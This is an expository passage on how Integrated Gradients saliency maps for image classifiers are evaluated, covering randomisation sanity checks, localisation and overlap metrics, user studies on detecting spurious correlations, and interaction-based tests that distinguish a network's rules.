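Researchers tested most of these changes to IG on photographs, where nobody knows which rule the network follows. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes maps hard to judge. If a bird species always appears in front of trees, a classifier may use the trees to identify it, so a map that highlights leaves could be wrong or could correctly show what the classifier used.

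Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by adding white shapes to stadium photographs, but this works only because the photograph doesn't affect the answer. With ordinary photographs, researchers have tested maps indirectly, by changing the network, combining several photographs, or comparing the maps with outlines of the labelled object.

### One set of features for every class

Maps for different classes can look alike, as Arras and colleagues noted, because an ordinary classifier treats the classes differently only in its last layer. The layers before it detect fur, wheels and leaves alike, and the last one weights these features differently for each class. Let $h_k(x)$ be the strength of feature $k$ in the last hidden layer and $w_{ck}$ its weight for class $c$. Apart from a constant, the logit for class $c$ is

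$$S_c(x) = \sum_k w_{ck}\,h_k(x)$$

IG is linear, so the map for the class is the same weighted sum of the maps for the features:

$$\mathrm{IG}(S_c) = \sum_k w_{ck}\,\mathrm{IG}(h_k)$$

The maps for "cat" and "dog" are therefore different weighted sums of the same feature maps. Suppose a photograph shows both animals, and each activates its own feature with a strength of 1. If "cat" has weights of 1 for the cat feature and −0.8 for the dog feature, IG gives the cat a total of 1 and the dog −0.8. If "dog" has the reverse weights, the cat gets −0.8 and the dog 1. In a map of absolute values, both animals are bright for either class.

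If a classifier has only two answers, their probabilities add up to 1, so the IG map for one is the negative of the map for the other, and the two maps are identical when the signs are dropped.

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog. Plain gradients mark both animals, whichever class the map is for. The IG map for "cat" has positive and negative pixels on both, so individual pixels don't distinguish them, but the scores add up to a positive number inside the cat's box and a negative one inside the dog's.

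The argument is about one network with several classes. It also applies to two networks with different rules if they use the same features, which may happen when both are adapted from the same pretrained classifier.

### Replacing the trained weights

If a map describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on several networks, including Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet photographs. They replaced the last layer's trained weights with random numbers and recomputed the maps, then repeated this for each earlier layer in turn until no trained weights remained.

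After researchers randomised several blocks of a model's layers, the bird's shape was still recognisable in the IG maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird. The researchers also measured the rank correlation between the original and new maps, which is 1 if both rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The maps remained similar when the researchers compared the absolute values of the IG scores, but when they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

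The cause is the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the IG formula. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, IG gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\,w_i$$

(Adebayo and colleagues have an extra factor of one half here, which doesn't affect their argument.) If the weights are random, the plain gradient is white noise, but the IG map is a noisy copy of the image.

This effect can be strong. Suppose four fifths of an image's pixels are black and the rest are white, and we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, each number equally likely to be positive or negative. If we ignore signs, the rank correlation between the two products is about 0.98, because the same black pixels are at the bottom of both rankings. With signs it is about 0, because the black pixels are now in the middle. In the letters-and-boxes pictures, where the objects cover only a few percent of the area, the correlation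 without signs would be above 0.999. Two networks with nothing in common would therefore produce maps that agree almost perfectly on which pixels are bright if we ignore signs.

Photographs have fewer black pixels, so the effect is weaker. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which describes attribution methods as games played on the network, repeats the test with 565 photographs. With all convolutional and linear layers randomised, the correlation without signs for IG was 0.21 on VGG-16, 0.28 on ResNet-50 and 0.27 on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For the plain gradient, it was 0.01, 0.15 and 0.00 on the same three models.

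Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. The signs in the IG maps changed, but the handwritten digits were still clearly visible in them. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows the same for gradient times input, where the outline of a 3 remains visible, and proposes a modified version that removes the outline.

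### Objections to the randomisation test

An outline can survive randomisation without being an error, because a random network also responds to the picture. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a single layer of random filters followed by ReLUs. The gradient at each pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and this pattern stays the same across a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges stand out in the map. In 2023, Binder and colleagues raised the related objection that similarity scores can stay misleadingly high because structure from the input survives when the upper layers are randomised. *Playing the Network Backward* takes up this objection.

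The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images that contain several objects, and compares a network trained to name a shape with one trained to name a digit. Maps from guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from a random network's maps. Both methods passed this test, although guided backpropagation had failed the original one. Readers need this kind of difference between maps to tell two rules apart, but the result is for those two methods, not IG.

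Results on Arras and colleagues' rendered scenes also contradict the original ranking. Guided backpropagation was among the most accurate methods there, although its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. The plain gradient had passed that randomisation test but was not among the most accurate. A method can therefore fail the test and still find the right object in a trained network.

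Passing the test doesn't show that a map reveals the rule either, since maps can change for other reasons. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on the same ten classes of photographs from different random starting weights. All reached between 87.4 and 89.1 percent accuracy. For plain gradients, the variation between copies was about 70 percent larger than their average map. Woerl and colleagues found that IG maps also differed between copies, enough to suggest that different parts of the image mattered. Some copies may have learned different rules despite their similar accuracy, but a difference between their maps isn't enough to show that they did.

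### Four photographs in one image

Tiling several photographs into one image gives the experimenter some control over which region matters. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 percent confidence. They then computed a map for the class of one tile and measured the share of the positive score that fell inside that tile, which would be 25 percent if the score were spread evenly.

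IG barely exceeded this level on VGG11 and ResNet18. Positive scores were nearly as likely to fall outside the correct tile as inside it. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) extended the work to deeper networks and found the same pattern.

The network can see all four tiles, so a score on another tile may be correct. In one grid with two breeds of dog, covering parts of the second dog changed the score for the first dog's breed. Rao and colleagues therefore built a variant that passes each tile through the convolutional layers separately and gives it its own output, which the other three tiles cannot affect. They also put a second photograph of the target class in the opposite corner, to detect methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

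In this variant, IG put nearly all of its positive score on the correct tile and none on the second photograph of the same class, while Grad-CAM highlighted both. IG's success follows from the zero-score property. The spread of scores in the ordinary grid must therefore come from the network's response to the other tiles, in the full image or in its faded versions.

When Rao and colleagues applied IG to the features in the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, most of the positive score fell on the correct tile, even in the ordinary grid. This is an easier problem because the map explains only the end of the network. But the result shows that the late features separate the tiles well, and that much of the scatter appears when IG traces them back to pixels.

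Much of that scatter cancels out when nearby scores are averaged. Rao and colleagues blurred the finished IG maps, replacing each score with a weighted average of the scores around it. The share in the correct tile rose substantially on both networks. With the widest blur, 257 pixels across on a 448-by-448 image, IG on VGG11 did better than Grad-CAM.

A simple model shows how averaging can have such a large effect. Suppose the pixel scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 in the correct tile and −0.03 in the others. About half the pixels in every tile are then positive, and the correct tile gets only 28 percent of the positive score. If we first average the scores over blocks of 1,000 pixels, the noise shrinks by a factor of about 32 and the correct tile's share rises to 92 percent. The original map already contained this information,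 but a measure that discards negative scores pixel by pixel could hardly detect it.

*XRAI* uses the same idea but adds up IG scores over image segments that follow edges. In the paper's photograph of a balloon, regions with many strong pixel scores drop out because their sums are close to zero.

If Integrated Gradients gives a whole object the wrong share of the credit, blurring or summing the scores cannot correct it. In the hand calculation for the rule in which Box2 selects Box1, the irrelevant letter has a total score of one half, however we group its pixels. Blurring also loses detail, so a blur more than half as wide as the image can show which quarter matters, but not which of two neighbouring objects.

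### How much of the score falls on the labelled object

The most common test on ordinary photographs measures the share of the map inside an outline of the labelled object. *Playing the Network Backward* gives recent figures for IG with a black baseline, using absolute scores and pixel-accurate outlines from ImageNet-S and Pascal VOC 2012. The table shows the average percentage inside the outline, with the plain gradient and the paper's own method for comparison.

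| Network and photographs | Plain gradient | IG | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet-S | 52.2 | 55.0 | 68.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-S | 48.1 | 51.0 | 71.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-S | 41.1 | 45.8 | 71.1 |
| ViT-B/16, Pascal VOC | 29.5 | 29.2 | 45.9 |

The ImageNet-S figures are close to those Murphy and Shrestha found using only positive scores. IG puts about half of its total score on the labelled object, slightly more than the plain gradient does. On Pascal VOC, IG has no advantage over the plain gradient.

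The highest-scoring pixels are not always on the object either. For the vision transformer on ImageNet-S, 50 percent of IG's 1,000 highest-scoring pixels lay on the object, hardly more than the object's share of the total. For VGG-16, the figure was 71 percent, so the highest scores did favour the object.

As in the letters-and-boxes test, these percentages depend on the size of the object. The table therefore lets readers compare methods on the same photographs, but not judge how far IG's scores are above those of an even spread. The figures on Pascal VOC could be lower only because the objects there are smaller.

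Putting a larger share of the score on the object doesn't make a map more faithful to the network. On the vision transformer, changing one setting of the paper's method raised its share on ImageNet-S from 46 to 72 percent, although the network stayed the same. AttnLRP, a form of LRP for transformers, put 64 percent of its score on the object, compared with 71 percent for the paper's method, but removing the pixels that AttnLRP ranked highest lowered the class score more.

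The test also shows little about confusion between objects. In Pascal VOC, each photograph counts once for every labelled class in it, apart from people, but the 2,293 test photographs yielded only 2,743 cases, so at least four fifths of them counted for a single class. The percentage is also the same whether the score outside the outline falls on another object, on grass or on sky.

If the background is useless for the task, a map that highlights it is definitely wrong. Domeniconi and colleagues created this situation by drawing six classes of geometric shape on the same set of crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Their networks reached about 99 percent accuracy. The team ran ten attribution methods, including IG, on these pictures to find out which ways of grading a map agree with the shape's true location.

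A popular measure called Average Drop agreed least. It dims each part of the image according to the map and records how far the network's confidence falls. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a map with a value of 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well as real attribution maps, although it contained no information about the network.

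## Comparing maps between images, and what people conclude from them

Localisation scores and removal tests evaluate one map at a time, but finding a network's rule usually requires comparing several, for instance to see whether a letter stays bright when a box appears beside it. Heatmaps are poorly suited to such comparisons because each has its own scale.

### Why brightness differs between pictures

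By completeness, the IG scores for an image add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so images with different outputs usually have different totals. Most software then divides each map by its own largest value, which hides the total.

In the following invented example, Text has the same score in two pictures. The objects cover equal areas, so one number per object is enough.

| | First picture | Second picture |
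|---|---|---|
| Score of Text | 2 | 2 |
| Score of Box1 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 4 |
| Displayed brightness of Text | 0.25 | 1 |
| Text's share of the total | 20% | 50% |

Text goes from faint to fully bright even though only Box1's score changed. Attribution shares, which divide by the total instead of the maximum, have the same weakness.

Readers can also mistake a bright map for a large change in the output. When each map is scaled separately, scores of 8 and 2 give the same picture as scores of 0.08 and 0.02, although in the second case the output has barely moved from its baseline value. Two objects with scores that sum to zero can even produce a fully bright map if the display ignores the signs.

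Using one brightness scale for all the maps solves this problem for a single network. If full brightness stands for a score of 8, Text appears at 0.25 of full brightness in both pictures. Comparing two networks is harder, because doubling all of a network's logits doubles every IG score without changing the network's answers. A higher score in one network therefore need not mean that it relies more on the object.

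### Large and small objects

Size also affects brightness. If both boxes have a total score of 1, each pixel scores 0.01 in the 10-by-10 box and 0.0625 in the 4-by-4 one, so the large box looks much dimmer. If the small box disappears and the large one keeps its score, the large one then appears at full brightness.

Clipping scores at the 99th percentile can reverse this impression. In a 64-by-64 picture, about 41 pixels lie above that percentile, but the small box has only 16 pixels, so the cap falls to 0.01 and both boxes appear fully bright. Depending on whether they are clipped, the same scores can therefore make Box2 look like the only important box or make both boxes look equally important.

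The sum of the scores over an object measures how much of the output's rise IG assigns to that object, while the mean score per pixel is closer to how bright the object looks in the map. For example, a dog photographed from half the distance covers about four times as many pixels, so if its total score stays the same, its average brightness in the map falls to about a quarter.

### What overlap scores leave out

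Intersection over union, a common way to grade maps, misses these differences because it discards the sizes of the scores. It keeps only the $K$ highest-scoring pixels, where $K$ is usually the number of pixels in the relevant object. It then divides the number of pixels that are in both this set and the object by the number that are in at least one of them.

In the two-object example from Kim and colleagues, pixels in the relevant object have a value of 1 and those in the irrelevant object 0.8. The relevant object has 247 pixels, and the attribution shares imply that the irrelevant one has about 99. The 247 highest-scoring pixels are all in the relevant object, so its overlap is 1 and the irrelevant object's is 0.

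In the next table, only the value of the irrelevant pixels changes. The table leaves out the blurring that Kim and colleagues apply to real maps before they select the top pixels.

| Value of each irrelevant pixel | Relevant share | Irrelevant share | Relevant overlap | Irrelevant overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 1 | 0 |
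| 1.01 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The overlap stays perfect while the irrelevant object goes from almost black to almost as bright as the relevant one. It then collapses when the irrelevant pixels become only 2 percent brighter.

Kim and colleagues had similar trouble with trained networks. Under the complex rules, the overlap with relevant objects dropped, but the overlap with irrelevant ones stayed fairly low, so the measure did not show where the attribution had gone. Overlap hardly changed with the number of objects, although the relevant share fell as objects were added. The result also depends on $K$. For a single IG map in which the letter was relevant, keeping more or fewer pixels changed the overlap considerably.

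### Numbers for a fair comparison

To compare IG maps of different images, a reader needs several numbers that a heatmap omits:

- **The raw total**, along with the network's output on the image and on the baseline. This shows whether there was much of a change to explain.
- **The signed sum, the absolute sum and the mean per pixel for each object.** The signed sum gives the object's net credit. The absolute sum reveals positive and negative pixel scores that cancel out, and the mean corrects for size.
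- **The number of objects and their sizes.** Half of the total is an even split between two equal objects, but two and a half times an even split among five.
- **One fixed baseline image.** If images $A$ and $B$ share a baseline, their totals differ by exactly $F(x_A) - F(x_B)$.

If the baseline is made from the image itself, for example by blurring it, two images with the same network output can have different attribution totals. Suppose the network outputs 10 for each of two photographs, but 0 for the blurred copy of the first and 6 for the blurred copy of the second. The attributions then sum to 10 for the first photograph and 4 for the second.

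Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist that covers part of this. Authors would name the output explained and the baseline, define what counts as a feature, and state whether they took absolute values of the scores or normalised, clipped or smoothed them. The checklist doesn't include the raw total. A reader who knows that a map was normalised still can't undo the scaling without the value the software divided by.

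These numbers make the amounts comparable, but the calculated entries for the AND and OR networks would still be identical for a picture with two boxes.

### Judging a model by its maps

Only experiments with people can show whether people can use such maps. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) showed IG maps to 54 participants, who had to decide whether a model was good enough to sell. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80 percent reported some experience with machine learning.

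Participants acted as quality testers at a company selling animal classifiers. For each model, they saw pictures of dogs from four breeds at a time, each with the model's answer and an attribution map. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, or IG with a black baseline.

The normal model had learned ten dog breeds from ordinary photographs. A second model had learned from pictures in which the background gave away the breed, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and a canyon for the beagle. The test pictures had the same backgrounds, so the model could give right answers for the wrong reason, and the maps were the main clue. These were the average ratings:

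| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Trained with telltale backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With gradient maps, the defective model scored about 1.5 points lower than the normal one, and with SmoothGrad about 1.8 points lower. With IG, it scored about a quarter of a point higher. The paper tests the differences between methods but not this gap between models, which could easily be chance if individual ratings vary by about a point. But participants clearly did not mark the defective model down with IG maps as they did with the other two methods.

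The reason is probably not that IG leaves backgrounds dark. Adebayo and colleagues used a separate network that told birds from dogs by their backgrounds, and compared each method's maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. IG had the highest similarity score of 15 methods, at 0.70 on a scale where 1 is identical. The two results aren't directly comparable because the pictures and networks were different, but they show that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that people will reach the right verdict.

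For all three methods, most participants said the defective model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected three other faulty models much more firmly: one with a random last layer, one trained on random labels, and one tested on unfamiliar breeds. In those cases they relied mainly on the models' wrong answers rather than the maps. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may be because people can check a dog's breed for themselves.

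### Does a warning help?

People might do better if they knew a model could be relying on something irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned one group about possible spurious signals and gave the other group no warning. Participants again rated a dog-breed classifier from 1 to 5.

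They saw SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of influential training images, results from TCAV, or no explanation, but none of them saw IG maps. TCAV measures how strongly the model's score for a class depends on a concept the user defines, such as a stripe pattern. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
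|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the warned participants who saw TCAV results gave the spurious model a median rating below the midpoint. SmoothGrad maps lowered its rating by a point compared with no explanation, but warning participants didn't lower it further. So people's difficulty with attribution maps wasn't only that they didn't know there was something to look for.

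### Similar maps from models with different rules

The computed part of the 2022 study does include IG. It compares models that rely on a planted signal, such as a hospital tag, with models that don't. The researchers counted a model as spurious if adding the signal switched its answer to the associated class more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10 percent of the time.

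They then compared each model's maps of tagged images with a map of the tag alone, using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity. For the dog classifier, the IG maps scored 0.79 when the model relied on the tag and 0.77 when it didn't. The scores were 0.67 and 0.46 for hand X-rays, and 0.47 and 0.41 for knee X-rays. SSIM also counts shared dark areas as similar, which may raise both scores in each pair. Even so, a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the dog classifier uses it.

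More recently, *Feature salience* (2026) reported the same pattern for watermarks on images. The relative importance of the watermark was about 2 for all the attribution methods tested, whether the watermark had been informative, uninformative, or absent in training. Visually striking features, such as bright or high-contrast areas, got high scores in all three cases. An edge detector, which doesn't use the model, behaved much like most of the methods.

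*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and it offers a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. The two positions can be compatible, because a program may detect consistent differences between two sets of maps even when a person doesn't notice them.

These are calculations about maps. They suggest that readers would be misled, but no reader took part in them.

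### Saying which features matter

People can recommend a model without understanding it. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues came closer to asking people for a model's rule. They made pictures of two kinds of abstract animal built from blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training data, colour and block shape were also related to the kind of animal. They changed one attribute at a time and confirmed that legs, colour and block shape consistently influenced the trained network, while background and posture did not.

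Participants had to mark each of these five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network. Of 240 people who completed the study, 192 gave valid responses. Each saw one kind of explanation, and none saw IG or any other attribution map:

- A grid of pictures sorted by the network's output led to 80.8 percent correct answers.
- Counterfactuals, which are series of pictures altered so that the network's output changes, led to 84.5 percent. The difference from the plain grid was not statistically significant.
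- Concepts, shown as example pictures with highlighted regions, led to only about 32 percent, although guessing would give 50.

Like heatmaps, the concept displays mark places in the picture. Colour, shape and legs share the same pixels, so highlighting those pixels can't show which attribute the network used. One participant complained that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Across all conditions, 38 people expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. IG maps also assign scores to places, so they would probably cause the same difficulty.

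The counterfactuals also changed the background very slightly, although it was irrelevant. Of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that the background mattered. Accuracy on the background attribute was 79 percent, compared with 96 percent for the grid. A faint irrelevant signal can therefore mislead people, and scaling each heatmap to its own maximum can make such signals much brighter.

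### Predicting answers and naming objects

Another way to test understanding is to have people predict a model's output. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) did this with 1,150 participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants studied five examples and then predicted the classifier's output on seven new ones, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that describes the experiment. The study found that the usefulness of individual attribution methods varied widely across the three scenarios tested.

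A control group saw maps of visually striking areas, computed without the classifier, and did worse than participants who had no maps. This matters for IG because object outlines can remain in its maps after researchers replace a network's weights with random numbers. A map that mainly reflects the picture may be worse than no map, although the experiment doesn't show that IG maps have this effect.

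Several studies also involve people, but ask them for different things. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate whether plain gradient maps gave enough information and inspired trust. Such ratings measure satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a map they have misunderstood. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed 43 participants a heatmap and a masked image and asked them to name the object from a list. This tests whether the highlighted region is recognisable, so a map that only traced the labelled object could score well regardless of what the network had used.

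*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) has a more relevant design. Its 200 participants looked at photographs with at least two different objects and had to say which object a map was meant to explain, without knowing the text prompt behind it. A map that highlighted both objects equally wouldn't help them choose. But they were identifying the object in a prompt that the researchers chose, rather than a rule that the model learned.

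*CoAX* (2026) examines how people reason from scores, using data with five attributes instead of images. When 20 students saw signed scores, they added them up in their heads to predict the model's decision. When they saw only the size of each score, some learned patterns in the scores and ignored the attributes. If people read heatmaps in similar ways, missing signs would make their sums wrong, and scaling each map separately would distort the patterns.

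None of these studies gave people IG maps and asked which rule about several objects the network followed. In the closest experiment, participants recovered questions from interaction maps, which are a different kind of map. Kim and colleagues base their claim that the methods are likely to mislead practitioners on measured shares and their own inspection of the maps. In one of the four pictures they show, Box1 looks like the most important object even for two networks whose rules don't use it there. They did not test how much Box1's larger size affects what a viewer concludes.

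## Tests that can tell the rules apart

A network that needs both boxes and a network that needs only one can have the same IG map. Removing a box from the picture and running each network again can tell them apart, because they respond differently to the change.

In the picture with both boxes, removing one box drops the output from 1 to 0 under AND, leaves it at 1 under OR, and halves it if the output is the average of the two boxes. Under exclusive-or, removing one raises the output from 0 to 1.

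### Present-or-absent tests

Removing objects one at a time can miss relevant ones. Suppose a picture contains Box1, Box2 and a B, and Box2 selects Box1 as the object that determines the answer. Removing Box1 changes the answer from yes to no. Removing Box2 changes nothing, because the B then determines the answer and also gives yes. Removing the B changes nothing, because Box1 still determines the answer. Single deletions therefore find only Box1. Removing Box2 and the B together changes the answer to no, which shows that either one was enough to keep the answer at yes when the other was removed.

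Even this doesn't prove that Box2 is a switch. A network that outputs yes when Box1 appears with either Box2 or a B would respond to all four edits just as a switch network would. The two networks differ on a picture with only a B, where the switch network outputs yes and the other outputs no.

Testing every combination removes such ambiguities. Three objects that can each be present or absent make eight pictures, and the answers to all eight determine the rule for those objects. In Kim and colleagues' pictures, it is safer to replace the B with an A than to delete it, because some of their networks never saw a picture without a letter in training. The seven rules then give these answers:

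| Rule | Both boxes, B | Box1, B | Box2, B | B only | Both boxes, A | Box1, A | Box2, A | A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Box1 | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Both boxes | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Box2 selects Box1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Box1 selects Box2 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
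| Box2 selects the letter | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Box1 selects the letter | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |

Every row is different, so the eight pictures together tell the seven rules apart. If we already know that the network follows one of these rules, we need only four pictures: Box1 with a B, Box2 with a B, the B alone, and Box1 with an A. Otherwise we need all eight, because there are 256 possible yes-or-no rules for three objects.

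Kim and colleagues in effect ran this test when they checked their networks' accuracy. The networks made so few errors that a few pictures of each kind, with the objects in different places, would be enough to identify the rule.

The test can also add objects, so unlike an IG map with a black baseline, it can show that an answer depends on a missing object. But the eight answers don't show how the network recognises a box, for example by its size or its corners.

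### Direct queries for smaller changes

Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved the limit on what IG scores can reveal about a model's behaviour near an image, also recommend querying the model directly. To test whether some features affect the output within a given range, the user draws random values for them from that range and runs the model on each. If the output changes even once, the features affect it within that range.

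The procedure never raises a false alarm, but it can miss an effect that occurs only for a few values. Suppose the features can vary by $\delta$, the effect has size $\varepsilon$ at its largest, and $L$ limits how steeply the output can change. With $p$ features and $n$ evaluations, the guaranteed probability of finding the effect is

$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{p}\right)^{n}$$

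In one example, 10 pixels form a watermark, each pixel can vary by 5 percent, and the user wants to detect a 1 percent change in the output. With $L = 1$, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 evaluations give a 90 percent chance of success. By the same formula, one pixel would need 5 evaluations, and 20 pixels would need more than 200 million. They also proved that no other way of choosing which inputs to evaluate does much better in the worst case. More efficient tests exist, but it is unclear which questions they are guaranteed to answer.

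In their experiments, published in 2024, they also used direct queries to find the correct answers. They changed single pixels in images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects, ran trained networks on 20 altered copies for each pixel, and checked whether IG scores predicted the results. On these image datasets, IG and the plain gradient both did about as well as guessing. The experiments tested single pixels, so they don't show how well scores summed over whole objects would do.

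### Measuring how two objects combine

A deletion test can be summarised in a number for each pair of objects. For two boxes, the number is

$$F(\text{both}) - F(\text{Box1 only}) - F(\text{Box2 only}) + F(\text{neither})$$

This quantity, called an interaction, measures how much the effect of adding one box changes when the other is present. It equals $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ for AND, $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ for OR, and 0 for the average, where each box has the same effect with or without the other.

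For the formulas used in the hand calculations, the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 F/\partial b_1\partial b_2$ gives the same numbers. It measures how fast the gradient for one box changes as the other box brightens. When Box2 selects Box1, the rule is $F = b_2 b_1 + (1-b_2)\,t$, and the derivative is +1 for Box2 with Box1 and −1 for Box2 with Text. When Box2 selects the letter, the signs reverse. The signs therefore distinguish these two rules, which receive identical IG scores in the full picture.

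In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee turn this idea into a method called Integrated Hessians. An IG score is itself a function of the image, so they apply IG to it. The score for pixels $i$ and $j$ is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

If the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere and both inputs rise from 0 to 1, the score is 1/4, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each average 1/2. Subtracting an input's interactions from its IG score leaves its main effect. These are the results for the picture with both boxes:

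| Rule | IG score of each box | Interaction, counted once for each box | Main effect of each box |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| OR | 1/2 | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| Average | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |

The method also shows why the switch, Box2, has an IG score of zero. When Box2 selects Box1 and all three objects are present, Box2's interactions with Box1 (1/4) and Text (−1/4) cancel.

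Many networks need an adjustment before these scores can be computed. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, without retraining, so the scores describe a slightly different network from the original.

Integrated Hessians, like IG, depends on faded pictures. For example, two networks might each average the boxes and output yes when the average passes a steep threshold. A single box gives an average of 0.5, so a network with a threshold of 0.55 follows the AND rule and one with a threshold of 0.45 follows OR. For a threshold $\theta$, the formula gives an interaction of $(1 + \ln\theta)/4$, which is about 0.10 for the AND network and 0.05 for the OR network. The OR value should be negative, but both are positive. Comparing the four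 complete pictures still gives +1 for AND and −1 for OR.

Janizek and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with ten features, where it identified the strongest planted interactions better than most earlier methods. The method is harder to use on images because a 64-by-64 picture has about 8.4 million pairs of pixels. To measure the interaction between two objects, a reader would have to add up the scores between every pixel of one and every pixel of the other.

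### Guessing the question from the map

Taylor-CAM avoids most of those pairs by working with regions of the image. Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, start from Grad-CAM, which scores the cells of a network's convolutional layer. Each cell $i$ holds a list of numbers $x_{i1}, x_{i2}, \dots$, and Taylor-CAM measures how the Grad-CAM score of one cell changes when the contents of another cell change:

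$$S_{ij} = \sum_m \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{jm}}\left[\sum_p x_{ip}\sum_k \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{kp}}\right]$$

The display draws boxes around the pairs of cells with the largest $S_{ij}^2$. These boxes show which objects the network combines, but squaring the score removes its sign, so AND and OR can still look alike.

Lerman and colleagues tested an interaction method, which scores pairs of image regions. They used a Relation Network, as Arras and colleagues did. Each picture contained six coloured shapes, and each question asked which shape was closest to a given one, which was furthest from it, or how many objects had the same shape. For each type of question, they took 20 pictures for which the network had answered correctly and checked whether the method's strongest interaction touched the relevant pair. Grad-CAM doesn't score pairs, so they checked its two strongest regions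 instead.

| Question | Taylor-CAM | Grad-CAM | GLIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 90% | 35% | 60% |
| Furthest | 55% | 50% | 35% |
| Same shape | 60% | 40% | 45% |

With 20 pictures per question, the gap between Taylor-CAM and Grad-CAM on "furthest" is a single picture.

They then asked ten people to work backwards from the maps. Participants saw the four strongest interactions in each of 15 pictures, and guessed the object of interest and which of the three questions the network had received. These are the percentages of correct guesses about the question, where chance is 33 percent:

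| Question | Taylor-CAM | Grad-CAM | GLIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 76% | 44% | 38.9% |
| Furthest | 55% | 14% | 38.9% |
| Same shape | 48.3% | 30% | 23.8% |

People could often recover the relation from pairs of highlighted regions, but did much worse with a map of single regions. They had more trouble finding the object of interest. With Taylor-CAM, participants were right 46.7 percent of the time for pink objects, but only 15 percent for orange and 10 percent for purple. Guessing among six colours would be right about 17 percent of the time.

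The study was small, and the pictures differed between methods, since the Grad-CAM sample had no purple object of interest. Participants also knew the three possible questions, while someone examining an unfamiliar classifier has no such list.

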